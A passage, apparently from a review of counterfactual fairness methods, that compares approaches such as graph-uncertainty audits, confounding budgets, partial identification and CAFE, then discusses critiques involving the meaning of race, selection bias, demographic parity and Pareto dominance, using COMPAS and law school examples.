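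Valério and colleagues also audited a gradient-boosting model in the simulation of 1,000 people where ruling out an arrow made the audit of logistic regression misleading. This model used the two features, X₁ and X₂, but not A. The table shows how the result depended on the experts' constraints.

| Constraint | Entropy for A and its descendants | Positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
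| None | 0.61 | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| Neither feature causes A | 0.37 | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.26 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.90 | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |

Wrongly forbidding the arrow from A to X₁ lowers the rate from about 0.6 to nearly 0. The measure of uncertainty does not reveal this error, because the entropy for A and its descendants is lower with the false constraint than with the correct one in the second row.

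The result with no constraints also needs careful interpretation. In about two thirds of the graphs, A probably has no effect on the features, so changing it switches no decisions. In the rest, changing A switches about 60 per cent of negative decisions. If so, the mean of 0.210 describes hardly any of the graphs. The mean also gives more weight to samples that leave more arrows undirected, because they produce more graphs.

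For the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. With no constraints, 100 samples produced 57 different partly directed graphs and 1,061 complete ones. They then assumed that race, age and sex do not affect one another and that no other variable affects them, which reduced the numbers to 29 and 352. Under these constraints, the audit gave the following results, where a positive prediction is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

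| Classifier | White defendants whose prediction becomes positive if black | Black defendants whose prediction becomes negative if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

The percentages are shares of the white defendants with a negative prediction and of the black defendants with a positive one. The narrow intervals show only how much the rates vary between the fitted models, with the classifier and the test set held fixed, so they understate the uncertainty in the rates. If a rate of 28.8 per cent came from 400 people, sampling error alone would be about 4 percentage points in either direction. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the linear equations and the assumption of no hidden common causes.

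Valério and colleagues suggest that if a new constraint increases the entropy, the data do not support it. Their own results with American census records make this rule doubtful. They required age, sex, race and native country to come before variables such as education and occupation, which is hard to dispute for sex, but the entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. They explain that the constraint ruled out unrealistic arrows to which the program had assigned high confidence, and that the remaining arrows had lower confidence.

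A developer could use the fitted graphs as the list of worlds for Multi-World Fairness, though Valério and colleagues did not try this. It would answer the conference reviewer's objection that discovery programs do not supply equations, but only for developers who accept linear equations. With 352 worlds, many of them nearly identical, the developer would need to keep the most common kind of graph from dominating the total penalty.

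### Hidden causes up to a budget

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, use a single causal graph and ask how unfair a predictor could become if features share hidden causes, a problem called unmeasured confounding. Family income, for instance, might raise both a student's grades and exam score but be missing from the data. In a model with additive noise, this confounding appears as a correlation between the features' error terms.

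In the law school example of Kilbertus and colleagues, race affects grades and exam scores, and grades also affect exam scores. The data usually cannot show how much of the link between grades and exam scores comes from this effect and how much from a hidden cause. They therefore vary the correlation due to a hidden cause instead of estimating it. The largest correlation they allow, p_max, is the confounding budget.

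1. Fit Model A, in which the error terms are independent, and train a predictor that uses only these errors. This predictor is counterfactually fair if Model A is true.
2. Choose a correlation within the budget and fit Model B, which has the same arrows but gives the error terms that correlation.
3. Use Model B to calculate each person's counterfactual features.
4. Calculate the error terms for those features with Model A's equations, as the predictor would, and see how much the prediction changes.

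The average squared change is the counterfactual unfairness. An expert can judge whether a given correlation, such as 0.3, is plausible and see how much unfairness it would cause. The developer can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest budget that produces it.

Hidden causes of this kind matter only if the equations are nonlinear or otherwise restricted. In linear models, the fitted effects adjust so that the total effect of race on each feature stays the same, as they do when a developer adds an arrow between features. A linear predictor that is fair in Model A is therefore fair in Model B. Kilbertus and colleagues use polynomial equations, so the effect of grades on the exam can vary with the grades themselves. The two models can then imply different shifts for the same student.

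In the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation moved away from zero, increased gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and jumped again near 1. Negative correlations caused less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early jump comes from a slight error in the form of the model and the late one from numerical instability. If so, neither jump is much evidence about hidden causes.

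The second test used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to predict a person's overall health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the sensitive attribute. The error terms of the three features have three pairwise correlations, and the worst case is not always the one with all three at their maximum. The correlations also limit one another. If one error term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two, those two must be correlated with each other. The program therefore searches for the worst combination by gradient ascent. The search can stop at a local maximum, so the true worst case may be higher than the figure it finds. The curve had the same shape as in the law school data.

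In both datasets, the fair predictor was less unfair at every budget than two ordinary predictors, one that used all the features and one that left out race. However, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how much the fair predictor's predictions changed with race, but how far the ordinary predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's. In a linear model, this understates the unfairness of the ordinary predictor that uses race. If changing race shifts its prediction by c and half the people have A = 1, the average squared distance is c²/4, while the squared change is c². The fair predictor's advantage may therefore be larger than the curves show.

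Multi-World Fairness protects against unfairness under a few specific causal models, while this method examines a range of them. But the models in that range vary in only one way. They all have the same arrows and the same form of equation, and in these experiments race shares no hidden causes with the features. The method also doesn't change the predictor, so a developer who finds too much unfairness needs another method to reduce it.

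### Bounds instead of a single answer

Some researchers drop the assumptions about equations and accept a range of answers. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* starts with the graphs that the discovery program FCI finds, which can include hidden common causes, and removes any graph that conflicts with expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, it samples many sets of equations and background variables that fit the data. Each sample gives one value for the unfairness, and the method reports the range that contains 95 per cent of these values.

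Sampling from all possible equations is feasible because the observed variables have only a few possible values. Whatever form a hidden variable takes, it can affect a few yes-or-no variables in only a limited number of distinct ways. The paper proves that if four such variables share hidden causes, a hidden variable with 17 states is enough to reproduce both the data and the measure of fairness.

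The resulting ranges are often wide. For a woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, the chance of a COMPAS score above 5 would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points higher if she had been a man. For a woman charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences, it would have been between 2 and 41 points lower. These ranges determine the direction of the effect but leave its size very uncertain. They also depend on the probabilities the researchers give to different equations before seeing the data, and on giving every remaining graph equal weight. For the worst case, the researchers suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values.

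The analysis of race shows how much the results depend on hidden causes. Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a score above 5. But the final graph contains no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race. The whole gap is what the researchers call a spurious effect. They still consider COMPAS unfair, because it may be inferring something like a defendant's postcode. In one passage they mistakenly describe the gap as the increase a person would have seen if they had been African-American. In this graph, changing someone's race would not change their score.

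Valério and colleagues found large effects of race in data from the same county. They audited their own classifiers and not the COMPAS score, but the more important difference is how the two methods treat the link between race and features such as prior offences. Valério and colleagues assume that nothing causes race and that there are no hidden common causes, so any link must be an effect of race. FCI allows for a hidden cause of both, such as where a person lives. A developer who chooses between these methods is therefore also choosing whether to rule out hidden common causes, which is the assumption that most affects the result.

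### Averaging over counterfactuals

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) again use probabilities in *CAFE*, but they average over what would have happened to a person instead of over fair classifiers. Their program predicts how an outcome would have differed under another treatment when the causal graph is unknown. They do not apply this general tool to fairness, but a developer could do so by treating the sensitive attribute as the treatment.

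CAFE is a neural network trained on many artificial problems. For each one, the researchers generate a random causal model with additive noise and no hidden common causes, and calculate one person's true counterfactual outcome under a new treatment. The network receives a dataset from that model, the person's record, and the new treatment, and learns to predict a probability distribution for the outcome. After training, it can make these predictions for a new dataset without searching for a causal graph.

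In one of the tests, which has a known answer, three variables T, X and Y each have a variance of 1, and each pair has a correlation of 1/2. Six graphs, one for each order of the variables, fit these data equally well. In the counterfactual, someone's T is 2 units higher.

| Order of the variables | Total probability | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Y before T (three graphs) | 1/2 | 0 |
| T first (two graphs) | 1/3 | 1 |
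| X, then T, then Y (one graph) | 1/6 | 2/3 |

All six graphs fit any amount of data equally well, so more data cannot narrow this distribution, and a good program should report all three possibilities with the right probabilities. The typical error in CAFE's estimate of the mean fell from 0.46 with 50 records to 0.09 with 1,000. In another test, where the data do determine the graph, CAFE had the lowest error of eight methods on six of seven datasets.

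For fairness, a developer could use this distribution to limit the probability of a large change across all the graphs, whereas Russell and colleagues' δ limits that probability within one causal model. The regulator's objection to averaging would still apply, because such a limit permits serious unfairness under an improbable causal model.

CAFE also has no input for expert knowledge. If T were race, a developer would rule out the four graphs in which another variable comes before it. The other two both imply a change of 1, so the uncertainty would disappear. Without that knowledge, half of the probability goes to graphs in which Y comes before race. CAFE also predicts only one outcome at a time, while a classifier needs all of a person's counterfactual features together. A developer might work around this limit by adding the classifier's prediction to the data as another variable and having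 CAFE predict its counterfactual value, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

The table compares these methods with Multi-World Fairness.

| Method | Source of the models | Hidden common causes allowed? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-World Fairness (Russell and colleagues) | A list written by the developer | Yes, if a listed model includes them | A classifier trained to be approximately fair in every listed world |
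| Averaging over worlds | A list with a probability for each model | Yes, if a listed model includes them | An averaged prediction that may be unfair in every world |
| Expert pooling (Zennaro and Ivanovska) | Experts' models, combined by a vote on arrows | Yes, if an expert's model includes them | A prediction that is fair in the pooled graph |
| Partly known graph (Zuo and colleagues) | All graphs that fit the data and background knowledge | No | A predictor that is exactly fair in all of those graphs, if it uses only definite non-descendants |
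| Graph-uncertainty audit (Valério and colleagues) | Graphs discovered in resampled data, under expert constraints | No | Switch rates for an existing classifier, with intervals |
| Confounding budget (Kilbertus and colleagues) | One graph with a range of correlations between errors | Yes, between features and up to the budget | An estimate of the worst unfairness of an existing predictor |
| Partial identification (*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*) | Graphs from FCI and expert knowledge, with any equations that fit | Yes | A range for the unfairness of an existing score |
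| CAFE (Han and colleagues) | Random additive-noise models, weighted by how well they fit the data | No | A probability distribution for one person's counterfactual outcome |

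## What every model on the list takes for granted

Adding a causal model to the list helps only if it differs from the others where they are wrong. Both law school models in Russell and colleagues' paper assume that a student's race could have been different while her background variables stayed the same, and that race is unrelated to those variables. If either assumption is false, adding a third model that shares it will not correct the error.

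### What changing someone's race means

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that nobody can evaluate a claim such as "if she had been white" without first saying what race is. They discuss three views.

- Essentialists regard race as a biological trait that people inherit.
- Sceptics hold that races do not exist, because no natural division of humanity corresponds to them.
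- Constructivists hold that races are real social categories, created by history and by unequal power.

There is no race to change if the sceptics are right, and constructivism implies that a person's race may be inseparable from the history that defines it. Only essentialism seems to let a developer switch a person's race and leave the person otherwise intact, and Kasirzadeh and Smart consider that view scientifically outdated. They conclude that counterfactual fairness can require an incoherent theory of social categories.

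They partly misdescribe the definition. They say it changes a person's race and keeps everything else the same, but counterfactual fairness also changes whatever race affects. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) argues that constructivists should prefer this kind of counterfactual, because a category that shapes people's lives cannot change on its own.

Kusner and colleagues had already answered the general objection in 2017. They call an intervention on race at a particular time a "notational shortcut" for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, researchers who randomise the names on job applications change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because people don't agree on what perceiving race means. They also suspect that the reply only serves to justify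 convenient assumptions. Silva calls the objection an "old favorite zombie". In his view, race having many aspects does not show that none of them can be a cause.

Silva is right about the logic, but the developer still has to say which aspects would change. The experiment with names supports a narrower counterfactual than the one in the law school models. Changing the name on a finished application does not change grades or exam scores, so the shift is (0, 0). Growing up as a member of another race could change both, as in the strict world, where the shift is (0.5, 1). A developer could list both worlds, although adding (0, 0) to the earlier list halved the score's allowable weights on grades and the exam.

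A list of several models can therefore accommodate people who mean different things by a change of race, but not someone who thinks that race cannot be separated from its supposed effects. If living under segregation is part of what race is, every model with an arrow from race to neighbourhood is mistaken. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries to avoid this problem with "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the structural equations the same and change the background variables to values that would have given the person another race. But because the background variables change, it is less clear that the comparison still concerns the same person.

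Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker judged a counterfactual by what happens in the imagined situations most like the actual one. Most people accept that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a history in which he pressed it and the mechanism failed would resemble ours far more closely than one with a nuclear war.

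Causal models reduce this vagueness, because the equations specify what stays the same. Pearl adds that people share a mental model of the world's causal structure. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people in different social positions form different models. Multi-World Fairness can handle this kind of disagreement, provided the developer consults those people when drawing up the list.

### Who gets into the data

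Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, raise a problem that arises even if everyone agrees on what the sensitive attribute is. Most models in this field assume that A has no causes, shares no hidden causes with the features, and is independent of the background variables. It follows that

X(a) is independent of A, for every value a,

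where X(a) stands for the features a person would have with A = a. Statisticians call this condition ignorability, and they normally expect it only in randomised trials. For law school applicants and sex, it means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would as a group look just like the women who applied.

Fawkes and colleagues ask readers to imagine the same claim about the 1950s. Most men who went to college then would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

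A small example shows how selection causes the error. Suppose people's ability is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal numbers at each level. A disability (A = 1) is unrelated to ability but lowers a person's test score by 1, and only people who score at least 2 apply to law school.

| | Applicants without the disability | Applicants with the disability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Test score | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
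| Average score | 3 | 2.5 |

The gap between the two groups of applicants is 0.5, half the true effect. A developer who fits an additive-noise model to these data and assumes ignorability will therefore estimate a shift of −0.5. The score X + 0.5A is exactly fair in that model, but in reality the disability lowers it by 0.5. With more features, the developer could list many linear models with different arrows between the features, but would still estimate the total shifts in every model from the same misleading gaps.

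Assuming ignorability holds in the whole population, Fawkes and colleagues prove exactly when such a model can still give the right counterfactuals. The condition is that a person's chance of entering the data, divided by the average chance in their group, stays the same if A changes. The counterfactual chance is divided by the other group's average. In the example, an applicant who scores 2 without the disability was certain to apply, and three quarters of her group did, so her ratio is 4/3. With the disability she would have scored 1 and not applied, so her ratio would be 0.

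A census or a random sample meets the condition. Otherwise, different influences on selection would have to cancel out exactly, which developers rarely have reason to expect. Fawkes and colleagues also give a test that can rule out the usual models, and they applied it to *Adult*, a popular dataset of American census records used to predict income. The usual models are wrong about sex if any group of women with the same features had more than about a 47.5 per cent chance of being included. Women in the census who met the entry rules, such as earning over $100 a year, were certain to be included.

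These results concern sex at birth, which is close to random in the general population. Race is a harder case, because a family's education, wealth and neighbourhood are related to a child's race from birth. Kusner and colleagues suggest treating the mother's race as a sensitive attribute too, but Fawkes and colleagues point out that the mother's race is related to the same circumstances one generation earlier.

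The problem affects every model in the 2017 experiments. Fawkes and colleagues list Russell and colleagues' paper among those that make the usual assumptions. The law school data contain only people who reached law school, and the COMPAS data contain only people who became defendants. Suppose police arrest black people on weaker grounds than white people. Black defendants would then have lower average "criminality" than white defendants, and models that treat criminality as independent of race would underestimate how much race affects criminal records. A classifier could meet the fairness criterion under both COMPAS models and still be unfair, because both models could share this error.

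Silva agrees that selection matters a great deal, but says counterfactual fairness allows A to have causes outside the sensitive attributes. He quotes the original paper, which allows a predictor to use a cause of A, and takes the blame for a confusing paragraph about it. So a developer can list worlds in which A is related to the background variables. In the disability example, the developer could list a world with the true shift of −1 alongside the one with the estimated shift of −0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the weight on the test score could then be at most 0.4.

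However, the developer cannot learn from the applicants' data alone that the true shift is −1. To estimate it, the developer would need information about people who did not apply, or further assumptions about who applies. Adding more worlds can address this objection, but only if they include selection or other links between A and the background variables.

The disability example also resolves a dispute about exceptional applicants. Fawkes and colleagues argue that an applicant who succeeds despite a severe disability is exceptional, but that the usual counterfactual would make her look average. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise her achievement. If a disability never raises anyone's score, a disabled applicant with the same score as a non-disabled one would have scored at least as high as the other if neither were disabled, and also if both were. Any predictor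 that rises with both of these hypothetical scores therefore ranks her at least as high.

Silva is right about the direction of the model's adjustment, and Fawkes and colleagues are right about its size. In the table, the average applicant with the disability scores 2.5. The fitted model adds 0.5, which raises her score to 3.0, the average for applicants without the disability. Her true score without it would be 3.5, so the model should have added 1.0.

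### Is it only demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, for example the same share of people with a predicted grade above 3. A developer can check this without a causal model. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, listing several causal models would be unnecessary.

Kusner and colleagues gave a condition under which fairness leads to parity. If a predictor uses only background variables that are independent of A and can be calculated exactly from a person's file, its predictions are also independent of A. For instance, if X = 2A + U, a predictor that outputs X − 2A is outputting U, which has the same distribution in both groups. If U can't be calculated exactly from the file, the program has to estimate it, and the estimates can have different distributions in the two groups.

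Fawkes and colleagues prove a broader result for exactly fair predictors under the usual assumptions. They first average the definition over everyone in one group, which shows that the group's predictions would have the same distribution if A changed for all of them. Ignorability then implies that these counterfactual predictions have the same distribution as the actual predictions in the other group.

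*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for the Berkeley example, assuming no confounding. Because the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, its decisions fail demographic parity and therefore the original form of counterfactual fairness. Someone who regards the choice of department as fair would need a causal model that allows that choice to influence admission.

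Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim that the converse also holds. They take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the background variable. Changing A does not change background variables, so the predictor is counterfactually fair in the resulting model.

Silva replies that calling a prediction a background variable does not make it one. Suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and each person has two potential values of X, one for each value of A, with correlation ρ between them. The predictor X satisfies demographic parity whatever the value of ρ. Suppose a person has A = 0 and X = 1.5.

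| Correlation ρ | Her X if A were 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | Average 1.2, standard deviation 0.6 |
| 0 | Average 0, standard deviation 1 |
| −1 | −1.5 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only in the first row, but no experiment can reveal ρ, because nobody has both values of A. Rosenblatt and Witter say that their result lets the developer choose the causal model. In Multi-World Fairness, this would let the developer add a world because the predictor is already fair in it, which gives nobody extra protection.

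Their experiments on the law school data are more useful. Predictions based on latent knowledge passed a test of parity across groups defined by race and sex. Predictions based on additive noise failed it, with differences so large that they would arise by chance with probability about 6 in 10¹⁵. The additive-noise model implies parity, so this is evidence against it. Russell and colleagues used a model of the same form for one of their two law school worlds. However, the dataset is large enough for the test to detect small departures from parity.

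Rosenblatt and Witter also tried a simple method that takes each student's rank within their own group and assigns the prediction at that rank in the whole population. Its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the latent-knowledge predictor and 0.908 for the additive-noise one. A developer who wants only parity can therefore get it with similar accuracy and no causal model.

When a predictor is trained on several worlds, the gap between the groups' average predictions depends on which worlds are on the list. Suppose one of them reproduces the data, satisfies ignorability and treats every effect of race as unfair. The gap then equals an average of individual counterfactual changes, so if none of these changes exceeds ε, the gap cannot either. The score with weights (0.4, 0.2, −0.3) has a gap of 0.1, exactly the tolerance, because this strict world is on its list. If the list contains only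 the grades-allowed and exam-allowed worlds, the score with weights (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) passes with a gap of 0.3.

A positive δ weakens this limit. For predicted probabilities, the gap can be as large as ε + δ(1 − ε). This is 0.565 when ε = 0.13 and δ = 0.5, the setting at which Russell and colleagues' two COMPAS classifiers matched.

Parity does not guarantee fairness in the other listed worlds. For example, predicting X satisfies parity in both coin worlds but is unfair in the XOR world. However, if the predictor is linear and every listed world has the strict world's shift, exact fairness only requires the groups to have equal average scores. Rosenblatt and Witter's criticism is strongest in that case, because the additional causal models add nothing to the requirement.

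### Policies that are worse on every goal

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the results of causal fairness even when the causal model is right. They prove that counterfactually fair policies are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another available policy that everyone with a stake in the decision would prefer.

Suppose a college has 50 places for 100 applicants, half of them from a group it wants to admit more often. In each group, 25 applicants have a 90 per cent chance of graduating and 25 have a 50 per cent chance. If exact fairness requires a lottery, the college can expect 35 graduates and 25 students from the target group. It could instead admit 26 students from that group and 24 from the other, choosing those most likely to graduate in each. It would then admit more students from the target group and expect more graduates, 44.6 in total.

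The theorem has several conditions:

- Decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about how much diversity matters.
- Every group contains some applicants worth admitting.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, without large numbers of people at exactly the same value.
- The applicant's actual and counterfactual values have a joint density, so neither determines the other exactly.

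The result holds for "almost every" distribution that meets these conditions, so there can be exceptions. It also compares applicants within a finite number of categories, but decisions that are exactly fair for every file are also fair on average within any such category.

The last condition excludes worlds with a fixed shift, such as the strict world, because a person's actual features determine the counterfactual ones there. In such a world, a college could use two admission cut-offs separated by the shift, treat everyone the same in both versions, and perhaps lose nothing on its other goals. The theorem is more relevant to worlds with random counterfactuals, such as the latent-knowledge world. Adding worlds to the list cannot help, because a policy that is fair in all of them is also fair in each one.

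A tolerance allows more policies, but the proof covers only exact fairness. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) say in a footnote about error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints, but they do not prove it.

How much the tolerance helps depends on whether it applies to decisions or predictions. Suppose first that it applies to decisions, here each applicant's chance of admission. In the example, the college could give the 50 applicants chosen by the better policy a 52.5 per cent chance and everyone else a 47.5 per cent chance. No two chances differ by more than 0.05, so this policy meets a tolerance of 0.05 in every possible world. It would produce about 35.5 graduates, only slightly more than the lottery would.

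A small tolerance cannot remove the problem if counterfactuals vary smoothly with a person's file. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that, under the theorem's conditions, any undominated policy admits everyone above a cut-off in each group and refuses everyone below it. If two applicants from the same group have almost identical files but fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, both would have had nearly the same chance of admission, p, in the other group. Approximate fairness requires p to be within ε of 1 for the applicant who was admitted and within ε of 0 for the one who was refused, which is impossible unless ε is at least one half. With a smaller tolerance, every permitted policy is dominated unless it admits or refuses an entire group.

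Russell and colleagues' tolerance usually applies to predictions. When it does, a college could meet the tolerance and still admit everyone above a cut-off, which might avoid the loss altogether. But it would do so by making admission depend on race for some applicants near the cut-off.

The preferred alternative may also be unavailable, because it can require a different cut-off for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. The same rule would be an obstacle to a Multi-World Fairness score that uses race as an input.

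The goals are also disputed. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) argues that the conflict between fairness and accuracy can disappear if the aim is to predict accurately in an unbiased population. Graduation rates may reflect discrimination, so a policy that produces fewer graduates today is not necessarily worse at finding talent. This weakens the case for maximising recorded outcomes, but it does not justify a lottery that ignores talent as well.

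Silva thinks people misunderstand counterfactual fairness if they expect it to produce efficient allocations. An institution can pursue diversity or other goals separately when it turns predictions into decisions. He takes more seriously the worry that an applicant admitted using a fair predictor may face the same disadvantages once she is a student, and may lose time and money if she fails. He argues that institutions should share that risk, for example by helping students transfer to a programme that suits them better.
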